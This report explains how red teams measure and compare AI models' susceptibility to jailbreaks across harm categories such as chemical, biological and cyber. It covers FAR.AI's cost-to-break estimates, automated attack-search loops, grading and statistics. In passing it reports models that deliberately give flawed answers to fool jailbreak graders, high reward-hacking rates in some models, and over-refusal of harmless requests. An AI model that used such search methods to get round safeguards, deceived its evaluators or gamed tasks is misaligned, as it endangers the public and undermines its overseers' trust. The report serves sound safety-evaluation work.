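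FAR.AI also adjusts for attacks that are near copies of each other. Suppose ten attacks work on each of two models, but those on the first are minor variations on one idea, while those on the second use ten different ideas. The second model has more separate weaknesses, so it counts as easier to break under FAR.AI's formula.

| Estimated cost of the first universal jailbreak | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
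|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5, with screening** | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| **Grok 4.5, without screening** | $719 | Over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening** | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screening** | $3,300 | Over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| **Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either way** | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

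"Over $14,200" is a lower bound for cases where random search found nothing. It relies on the rule of three, a standard statistical result. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the possible attacks would succeed, and an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one that works. FAR.AI converts that limit into dollars. The bound reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the safeguards, so the identical figures for Grok's biology protections and Claude Fable 5's do not mean the two are equally strong.

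Changing FAR.AI's screening rule or the 75% threshold changes the dollar amounts considerably, but the models' order stayed the same in every variation FAR.AI tried. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second cheapest.

FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less precise than the technical paper on two points. It gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, but that is the average across all the jailbreaks found, and the first one cost an estimated $206. It also describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the technical paper records no universal biological jailbreak for that model from either search.

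### Why biology stood out

Biology was the only domain in which random search failed on all four models. The expert-guided search found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for the next version, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. Someone who looked only at biology would have concluded that Grok's safeguards had improved in every domain.

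Filters probably explain part of the pattern. When FAR.AI sent its biological requests without any attack, Gemini's systems blocked 97% of the technical ones and all of the openly harmful ones before the model generated anything. They blocked none of the requests about cyber, explosives, or radiological and nuclear threats. Grok's systems blocked over 80% of biological requests. But blocking plain requests doesn't guarantee resistance to disguised ones. Grok's systems blocked 39% of chemical requests, and chemistry was still the easiest domain to break.

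Grading errors may explain some of the rest. Compared with human labels, FAR.AI's automated graders missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If those misses fell at random, even a perfect biological jailbreak would be scored as working on about 67% of requests, below the 75% needed to count, while a perfect cyber jailbreak would score about 89%. The biological figure rests on only 60 human-labelled jailbreaks, and the misses can't have been fully random, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass. Still, the test was harder for attacks to pass in biology than in cyber. FAR.AI argues that grading errors don't affect its comparison between models, which is reasonable, but they could affect a comparison between harms.

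### The Minimal Standard and its limits

FAR.AI published the results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the library's attacks reliably produces usable help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattacks. All the necessary defences are publicly described and several developers already use them, so a developer whose model fails could have prevented the weaknesses. FAR.AI treats the standard as a minimum, and a model that passes may still be insecure.

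One reason is that FAR.AI left out dynamic attacks, which adapt to the target's answers and can be especially effective against well-protected models. They were too expensive to run across thousands of combinations. AISI's experience suggests that the omission matters. By December 2025, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's testers had broken every frontier system they examined, although the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer than those systems and may resist persistent human attackers better, but FAR.AI's zeros don't establish that.

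Rohin Shah, director of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI partly agrees, stating in *AI Security Leaderboard* that it did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would give a misuser any uplift. It also tested the models only in direct conversation, without tools. Its cost figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting the actual cost of an attack.

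Gemini failed on more than a few mild requests, which weakens Shah's objection. Half of the requests in each domain were specialised questions, and 231 of the 500 expert-guided attacks worked on at least three-quarters of a domain's requests, the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Still, the objection shows that the number of universal jailbreaks doesn't measure danger. Grok 4.5 had 448 to Gemini's 249, but Gemini's could matter more if its answers were more accurate.

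### Quality-diversity search

Most attacks produced by random combination fail. A search could instead improve the attacks that have worked best so far, but this tends to produce many versions of the same attack. Quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computing, avoids this by keeping the best attack of each kind.

The tester first draws a grid with harm categories on one side and broad attack styles on the other. With 12 harms and 10 styles there are 120 cells, each with room for one prompt. The search then repeats a short cycle:

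1. Pick a prompt already in the grid.
2. Choose a cell, and have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's harm and style.
3. Send the new prompt to the model under test.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt obtained.
5. Keep the new prompt if its answer is more harmful or if the cell is empty. Otherwise, discard it.

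In this way, a prompt that works for fraud can be the starting point for one about privacy, which may later lead to one about weapons. The search keeps a weak prompt in a cell until it finds a better one, so difficult harms stay in the search even when easier ones give quicker results. At the end, the tester has up to 120 different attacks and can see which harms have working attacks in many styles and which have them in only one.

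Each cell of the finished grid holds the best result of many attempts, so the grid does not show how susceptible the model is to each harm. The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a model fails on 2% of attempts in some cell, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing a failure, and 200 attempts have a 98% chance. Two harms with the same failure rate can therefore look different because one received more attempts. The search also optimises for the judge's scores, so if the judge gives high scores to alarming language, the grid will fill up with answers that sound dangerous but contain little useful information.

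The tester can turn the grid into failure rates by keeping the prompts unchanged after the search ends and running each one a fixed number of times on new requests. FAR.AI's second stage has a similar purpose because it requires attacks that succeeded during the search to succeed again on requests that weren't used to select them.

### Moving effort toward the failures

All of these methods can spread attempts evenly across harms or concentrate them where failures appear. People naturally concentrate their attempts, and so do some automated attackers. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained over many rounds to attack other models, while it trained those models to resist. When GPT-Red finds a new attack, it tries many versions to find which works best in a given situation. OpenAI focused it on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions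 in text that a model will read. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a type of attack its researchers had not seen before, and that training against GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 its most robust release at the time.

Thompson sampling is a simple rule for deciding how far to chase failures. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between options whose success rates are unknown. Applied to harm categories, it works like this:

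1. For each category, keep a count of failures and of safe answers. Add one to each count at the start, so that no category begins with a rate of exactly 0% or 100%.
2. Treat each pair of counts as a probability curve (a beta distribution) over the category's possible failure rates. The curve is wide when the category has had few tests and narrows as results come in.
3. Draw one random value from each curve.
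4. Send the next prompt to the category with the highest draw.
5. Grade the answer, update that category's counts, and repeat.

A category can have the highest draw because the model has often failed in it, or because it has had so few tests that its curve still reaches high values. The rule therefore tests every category early on and later puts most of the prompts where failures are common.

Suppose a team has sent 20 prompts each on fraud and biological weapons, and the model failed on 6 of the fraud prompts and none of the biological ones. After adding one failure and one pass to each category, the average failure rate is 7/22, or 32%, on the fraud curve and 1/22, or 5%, on the biology curve. Biology gets the next prompt if its draw is higher than fraud's, which has about a 1 in 230 chance of happening.

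Now suppose the true rates are 30% and 5%, and the team has 200 prompts left. Splitting them evenly would produce about 35 failures. Thompson sampling would send nearly all of them to fraud and find about 60, which is clearly better for a developer who wants examples to train on.

### Why chasing failures distorts the profile

The same team still knows almost nothing about the model's failures in biology, despite knowing a great deal about fraud. Twenty biology prompts without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because a model with a true failure rate of 14% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. Thompson sampling would probably allocate none of the remaining 200 prompts to biology. The profile would then show a 0% failure rate for biology, the more severe harm, based on at most a tenth as many tests as the fraud figure.

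A search that leaves a category after a run of safe answers underestimates that category's failure rate on average, which adds to the error from small samples. Suppose the team follows a simpler rule, sending 10 prompts to a category, stopping if all the answers are safe, and otherwise sending 90 more. If the true failure rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that the first 10 answers are all safe and the team records 0%. Otherwise, the recorded rate averages 10.5%. The average across both cases is 6.9%, about a third too low. This happens because further testing corrects an early excess of failures, but the team stops testing when the first 10 prompts produce none.

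Conversely, the search can overestimate the model's susceptibility in the categories it favours. If the attacker also improves its prompts as it goes, its fraud attacks will be more refined, as well as more numerous, than its biological misuse attacks. The failure rate for fraud will then rise even if the model's defences are equally strong in both categories. Comparing models by overall success rate is also unreliable, because each model's rate will mostly reflect its weakest category, which may differ between models.

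A team can avoid most of this by dividing its prompts between measurement and search. With 9,700 prompts and 12 harm categories, it could first test each category with 400 prompts, using the same mix of attacks. That takes 4,800 prompts and measures a 10% failure rate to within about 3 percentage points. The team would compute its profile only from those results. It could then use the other 4,900 prompts to search for failures, and list what it finds separately as weaknesses to fix.

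If the later search finds a strong new attack, the team should try it in every category, since testing it only on fraud doesn't show whether it works on biology. FAR.AI's first stage likewise tries each of the 1,500 attacks on 8 requests in each of the five domains before dropping any.

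## Grading answers and computing a profile

A broad search leaves a team with thousands of answers. The team has to decide which are failures and then compute a failure rate for each harm. Choices at either step can change which harm looks worst.

### Ways to judge an answer

The simplest test is to check whether the model refused. A program looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. This can misgrade an answer if the model refuses in words that aren't on the list, apologises and then complies, or complies uselessly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that agreed to a request about making a bomb and then supplied a recipe for a sauce, which a phrase list would count as a successful attack.

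Model graders take the answer itself as input. Some are classifiers trained on examples of safe and unsafe text. Others are general language models, which also receive grading instructions and usually the original request. The instructions may be a single line calling for a harm score from 1 to 5, or a rubric that lists what an answer must contain to count as harmful.

Only specialists can reliably tell whether a technical answer is correct. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), some models respond to jailbreaks with instructions that sound harmful but are deliberately flawed. These answers fooled every popular jailbreak grader tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Simple tests of a model's internal activity detected them, but outside testers of a commercial product rarely have access to that activity. If specialist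 time is limited, specialists can read the answers that a model grader flags and a random sample of the rest.

### FORTRESS: a rubric for every prompt

In *FORTRESS*, Scale AI's benchmark for national security and public safety, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) combine human-written rubrics with model graders. They published 500 adversarial prompts, of which 180 concern CBRNE threats, 132 political violence and terrorism, and 188 criminal and financial activity. They left out offensive hacking, partly because they could not set an objective risk threshold for an automated grader.

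Experienced red-teamers wrote the prompts in March and April 2025, trying ideas on models from several developers until something worked. For each prompt, they wrote a benign twin, which is a harmless request on the same subject, and 4 to 7 yes-or-no questions about the answer to the prompt. One prompt is a request for a modernised version of a 1950 robbery in Boston, including how the thieves defeat current security systems. Its twin is a request for only an account of the original robbery.

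The scoring works as follows:

1. Three language models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each rubric question about the reply.
2. The majority decides each question.
3. The reply's score is the percentage of questions with a "yes", so three out of five gives 60.
4. The average over all prompts is the model's risk score.
5. Another language model checks which benign twins the tested model refused. The percentage refused is the over-refusal score.

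Lower is better on both scores. The table gives results for five of the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

| Model | Risk: political violence and terrorism | Risk: criminal and financial | Risk: CBRNE | Over-refusal: CBRNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 11.3 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.8 |
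| **o3** | 17.0 | 20.4 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 26.2 | 43.9 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro (later version)** | 59.0 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 0.6 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 78.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4's risk score was nearly three times as high for crime as for CBRNE, a gap that its overall score of 28.9 doesn't show. DeepSeek-R1 was about equally weak in every category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had similar CBRNE risk scores, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 28% of the benign twins, the harmless CBRNE requests, while Claude Opus 4 refused under 3%. Part of the older model's low risk score therefore probably came from avoiding the subject.

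The subcategories within these three domains have few prompts. FORTRESS has 37 chemical prompts, 30 biological ones, and 47 for radiological and nuclear threats combined. FORTRESS highlights o3's very low score of 3.57 on illegal weapons, but that category has only nine prompts.

A risk score also differs from a failure rate. A score of 15 could mean that 15% of the answers got a "yes" on every rubric question and the rest got none, or that every answer got a "yes" on about one question in seven. To calculate a failure rate, a team has to choose a cut-off, such as counting an answer as a failure when at least half of its questions get a "yes".

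The model graders agreed with people 89% of the time overall and 88% of the time on CBRNE. These figures probably overstate how often they would agree with people on new rubrics, because Knight and colleagues had already revised ambiguous questions and discarded the 60 rubrics with the lowest agreement. The human labels are also limited because the red-teamers lacked deep knowledge of the individual domains.

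Newer models have done better. The lowest risk score on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which uses 1,010 public and private prompts, is 8.2, compared with 13.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same prompts. Some of that improvement may be due to outdated prompts, since the red-teamers chose attacks that worked in early 2025.

### How the definition of success changes a profile

Many researchers don't define what they count as harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to a grading model.

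To see how much the choice of grader matters, Wan and colleagues had eight automated graders judge the same 2,080 answers. The answers came from running two attacks on two old open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same 520 harmful requests each time. Wan labelled the 1,040 answers from one of the attacks by hand and counted 48 as harmful. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, an answer counted as harmful if it gave steps toward the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For milder ones, such as fake news, the answer had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

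| Grader | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human labels** | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| **Refusal phrases** | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| **Llama Guard 3 (classifier)** | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| **HarmBench (classifier)** | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| **OpenAI Moderation (classifier)** | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| **GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria** | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
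| **GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria** | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama-2 and Llama-3 were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, but that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2, and that gap was significant.

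The errors clustered by subject, which would distort a susceptibility profile. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful answers from Llama-3, and 14 of those were about misinformation. OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category, and 23 of its 35 misses were on that subject. It also wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers, of which 32 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It checks the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. A team using either tool would therefore underestimate Llama-3's weakness on misinformation, and a team using OpenAI Moderation would also overestimate its weakness on weapons.

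The success rate also depends on the cut-off. On the 1–5 scale, it is 4.6% if scores of 3 or more count as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 does.

High overall agreement between graders can hide this. The eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of them clear refusals or other obvious failures of the attack. But 39 of the 48 harmful answers were among the 112 on which the graders split. Very large differences between attacks remained whichever grader was used. The other attack, which alters the model itself to suppress refusals, beat the one whose answers were labelled by hand by at least 58 percentage points under every grader.

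These results come from two old models and one human annotator, so they don't show how large the effect would be on a current product. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, check the grader against a small labelled sample, publish the grader's instructions and cut-off, and consider reporting results from more than one grader.

### Correcting for grading errors

If a team knows how often its grader errs, it can estimate the true failure rate. Let *t* be the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and *r* the true rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the measured rate will on average be

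*m* = *t* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

Solving for the true rate gives

*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In one of their examples, two systems both fail half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. Yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more failures on the second.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the measured rate is about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless.

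A team needs separate estimates of *t* and *f* for each category, because some harms are harder to grade than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four model graders with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five attack methods. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm.

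The paper's title overstates the problem, because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged. This left out the clear refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The errors still matter because a failure rate counts the flagged answers. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) to be harmful, so most of the attack successes the first grader reported were false. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

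Adding graders may not help much if they make the same mistakes. On several types of request, the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. FORTRESS's panel of three scored 92.98 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms, while o3 alone scored 92.90.

### From counts to a range

If *x* of *n* answers in a category are failures, the failure rate is *p* = *x*/*n*. The team also needs a range of plausible true rates, because another sample of prompts would give a different count. The textbook 95% range is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this formula is unreliable when failures are rare, because the width of the range shrinks to zero as *p* approaches zero. For example, a team that saw no failures in five prompts would report a failure rate of 0% ± 0%.

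The Wilson interval avoids this problem. Its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In simulations of pass-or-fail data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and a close relative, the Jeffreys interval, performed best.

For a category with no failures, the rule of three, which FAR.AI used in its cost estimates, gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate *p*. This is because the chance of *n* safe answers in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, about 3.8/*n*, because the interval allows for error on both sides.

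### A worked example

The following profile is invented. A team tests a public chatbot that has web search, sending each prompt once and using the same mix of attacks in every category. It keeps these measurements separate from the results of any later tests meant to find failures.

| Category | Failures / prompts | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 36/300 | 12% | 8.8–16.2% |
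| **Chemical** | 9/300 | 3% | 1.6–5.6% |
| **Biological** | 0/50 | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| **Radiological** | 2/20 | 10% | 2.8–30.1% |
| **Nuclear** | 0/300 | 0% | 0–1.3% |

For fraud, *p* is 0.12 and *z*²/2*n* is 0.0064, which add up to 0.1264. The term after the ± sign is 0.0373, and the divisor is 1.0128. The interval therefore runs from 0.0891/1.0128, or 8.8%, to 0.1637/1.0128, or 16.2%.

Someone who sorted the table by failure rate would put fraud first, radiological second and chemical third, with biological and nuclear tied for last. The data support only part of that order:

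- The chatbot fails more often on fraud than on chemical, biological or nuclear requests.
- It fails more often on chemical requests than on nuclear ones.
- It fails more often on radiological requests than on nuclear ones.

The intervals do not overlap in any of these five comparisons. The differences are also statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, after correcting for ten comparisons. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a team should test close cases directly.

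The other five comparisons are unresolved. The radiological rate could be well above the fraud rate or below the chemical one. The model could be as weak on biology as on chemistry, because a true failure rate of 3% would produce no failures in 50 prompts about 22% of the time. The observed failure rate is 0% for both biology and nuclear, but the upper limit for biology is more than five times higher. Another 250 biological prompts without a failure would lower it to the nuclear limit.

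A stricter definition of failure could remove one of the supported rankings. Suppose 24 of the 36 fraud failures and one of the nine chemical failures were partial answers with heavy caveats. If the team counts only full answers, the failure rate for fraud falls to 12/300, or 4% (2.3–6.9%), and the rate for chemical falls to 8/300, or 2.7% (1.4–5.2%). The data would no longer show that fraud is the weaker category.

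Grading errors could matter just as much. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, about six of the nine chemical failures are probably false alarms. The whole profile has only 47 flagged answers, so people can check every one. They should also read a random sample of the 923 that passed to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

### Reused templates

The intervals above assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. But a team often writes one template, such as a fictional framing, and inserts many different requests. If the model refuses one request despite the framing, it will probably refuse others, so ten prompts from one template provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts.

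A standard formula for the effective number of prompts is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. It runs from 0, when prompts that share a template are no more alike than any others, to 1, when they all give the same result.

Suppose the 300 fraud prompts came from 30 templates with ten prompts each, and *ρ* is 0.5. The effective number of prompts is 300/5.5, or about 55, and the fraud interval widens from 8.8–16.2% to 5.8–23.2%. If the chemical prompts had the same structure, their interval would be 0.7–11.5%, and fraud would no longer clearly rank above chemical. In the extreme case where *ρ* is 1, 300 nuclear prompts from ten templates would count as ten, and the upper limit of the nuclear interval would be about 28% instead of 1.3%.

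Researchers can also handle this by resampling whole groups of related trials instead of single ones, a method called the cluster bootstrap. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) applies it to language models playing strategic games, where repeated trials share a prompt. The intervals for individual models were a median of 4.1 times wider than the Wilson intervals. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this is like having about one-seventeenth as many independent trials. The loss in red teaming may be larger or smaller, and a team can measure it only by recording which template produced each prompt.

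### Combining cells

A single figure for all CBRN threats depends on the mix of prompts. Adding the four CBRN rows of the example gives 11 failures in 670 prompts, or 1.6% (0.9–2.9%). Averaging the four rates with equal weight gives 3.25%, and nearly all the uncertainty in that average comes from the 20 radiological prompts.

The combined rate is a weighted average of the cells' rates. Pooling the counts across cells weights each cell by its number of prompts, which makes sense only if those numbers reflect something real, such as how often users ask about each subject. Otherwise, the team should choose the weights deliberately.

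Statistical models offer a compromise between separate rows and one total. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, recommends mixed models, which can estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the difficulty of individual questions. It also distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Red teams usually care about the latter, since a fraudster won't use their exact prompts.

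A mixed model can also use data from similar cells to improve the estimate for a small one. For the invented chatbot, it would pull the radiological estimate down toward the other CBRN rates. That is sensible if the two radiological failures happened by chance, but it would hide a real weakness if the developer had overlooked the subject. A team that uses such a model should still report the raw counts.

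### One attempt or many

The rates so far are for a single attempt, but a determined attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the model fails on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is about 64%, so a quality-diversity grid can't serve as a table of failure rates. Repetition also narrows the differences between categories. In the worked example, the model fails four times as often in the fraud category as in the chemical one, but over 50 attempts the formula gives 99.8% for fraud and 78% for chemical. Two categories are therefore comparable only if the team allowed the same number of attempts in both.

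Researchers have broken this rule in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but gave its own attack 392 tries at each request and the rival one. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once on 98% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to the old Llama 2 7B chat model without any attack. With 50 tries each and a setting that made the answers highly random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

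Real attempts are not independent, partly because attackers learn from refusals and partly because some requests are much harder than others. If half the requests succeed on 4% of attempts and half never succeed, the average is 2%, but only about 44% of requests will succeed within 50 attempts, compared with 64% if every request had a 2% chance on each attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar pattern for 159 harmful requests. The formula describes each request well, but the average success rate across requests rises more slowly because some have a very low chance of success.

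A model may also become more cautious after refusing earlier in the same conversation, and a provider may ban the account.

False alarms also build up with repeated tries. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 50 tries will produce at least one false success 39% of the time, even against a model that never gives a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

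### Comparing categories fairly

Even with perfect grading and plenty of prompts, two categories are comparable only if their prompts are equally difficult and specific. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Its creators had reported success rates of 80% to 94% without any attack for some categories, such as adult content. These rates were high largely because the requests were mild. One of the adult prompts was a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which a model has no reason to refuse. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly could not be answered without breaking the provider's policy.

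In FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues assigned each red-teamer to one risk category, so a higher score for crime than for CBRNE may partly reflect who wrote the prompts.

A team comparing languages or settings can match prompts closely. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) varies language (English or Korean) separately from cultural setting (American or Korean) across 1,235 tasks, so its users can tell the two effects apart. A team can't match prompts as closely across different harms, such as a fraud request and a nuclear one. It can still use the same attacks and the same number of templates for each harm, ask for the same level of detail, and have reviewers rate the prompts for specificity before testing any model.

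Benign twins and capability checks help explain why a category has a low failure rate. The team can check capability by testing a version without safeguards, if the developer provides one, or by asking harmless technical questions of similar difficulty. If the chatbot has web search, the team should leave it on during the check, since search may supply what the model doesn't know.

The invented chatbot's zero failures in 300 nuclear prompts could mean three things:

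| Benign twins | Capability check | Likely meaning of zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers nearly all | Strong | The safeguards distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Chatbot refuses many | Strong | The safeguards block much of the subject, at a cost to legitimate users |
| Chatbot answers nearly all, often wrongly | Weak | The model may have had little harmful help to give, so the safeguards remain largely untested |

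In the last case, the zero could disappear with the next upgrade to the model, even if the developer leaves the safeguards unchanged.

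## What published comparisons across harms have found

Published profiles of real models consistently show that some models are far easier to misuse than others. The findings are much less consistent on which harms a given model handles worst, and the ranking of the CBRN domains changes from study to study.

### Enkrypt AI's study of ten models

Few studies report all four CBRN domains separately. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) does so for ten commercial models as they stood in the second quarter of 2025. Its results are now dated, since the models it tested, such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, have newer successors.

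The team works for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells red-teaming services and so benefits when models look unsafe. A method developed by Enkrypt's own researchers produced 200 of the prompts, 50 for each domain. The team added 180 prompts from FORTRESS, the national security benchmark, and sent every prompt in three forms: plain, with the text disguised, and wrapped in nested role-play. Two raters judged each of the 11,400 answers safe or unsafe.

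The median success rate across models was 71.3% for chemical weapons, 65.7% for biological, 58.2% for radiological and 55.1% for nuclear. Success rates varied more with the form of the attack than with the domain. On Enkrypt's own prompts, the median rose from 33.8% for plain requests to 51.5% for disguised text and 86.0% for role-play. The FORTRESS prompts succeeded 60.3% of the time even in their plain form, probably because the red-teamers who wrote them had already built attacks into them.

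The choice of model mattered most, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. The abstract gives 2% for Claude Opus 4, the most resistant model, and 96% for Mistral Small, the least resistant, while the conclusion gives 13% and 94%. The abstract's figures are extremes, since Opus 4 ranged from 2% to 28% depending on the attack, and Mistral Small from 89% to 96%. The conclusion's figures are fairer to quote because they appear to be overall rates. The paper also reports an 87-point gap between the two models, which matches neither pair and seems to come from subtracting 2 from 89.

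The models' overall rates spanned 81 points, while the domain medians spanned only 16. Even that 16-point spread may reflect the prompts more than the models. All ten models answered the same 50 Enkrypt prompts per domain, so adding models did not enlarge the sample of chemical or nuclear requests. Neighbouring domains differ by only 3 to 8 points, and the paper gives no margin of error for these differences.

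The raters also counted an answer as unsafe if it only repeated harmful content from the prompt. A domain whose prompts contained more technical detail could therefore score worse even if the model added nothing. Success rates differed more between kinds of request than between any two domains. Requests to enhance a dangerous material succeeded 92.9% of the time, while requests for novel ideas succeeded 58.7% of the time.

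The paper also contains smaller careless errors, such as the wrong authors and year in its reference for FORTRESS, which Knight and colleagues published in June 2025.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The best public source on chemical and biological misuse of current models is the tracker run by Gray Swan, the company behind the Hazard Hunt contest. Gray Swan has scored 54 models on both a chemical weapons benchmark and a biological weapons benchmark. Both benchmarks use jailbreaks in single messages and in longer conversations. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

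The table gives results for three models that Gray Swan added in November 2026. The first two columns of figures show the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. The last column shows how often the model cheated to complete an ordinary task (reward hacking).

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
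| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These rates are far below Enkrypt's, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the two teams used different prompts and attacks.

All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, but the difference could be due to chance if the benchmarks included too few attacks. A tester needs roughly 1,500 independent attacks in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 1.4% and 2.9%, and about 35,000 to detect the half-point gap for Gemini 4 Neon. The agreement between the three models adds a little support, but less than three separate studies would, because the models faced the same benchmarks.

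At the rates in the table, 15 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and a 36% chance of breaking its biological safeguards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

Models rank differently on other risks. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking, according to iAfrica. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest to compromise by prompt injection, at 2.3% and 2.5%, but neither was among those seven. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of the reward-hacking runs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was among the weakest on prompt injection, at 94.3%, as was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 64.7% according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to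 Achieve Higher Scores*.

These tests use different units. Gray Swan's prompt-injection rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, so 2.3% there is much better than 2.3% on the chemical benchmark.

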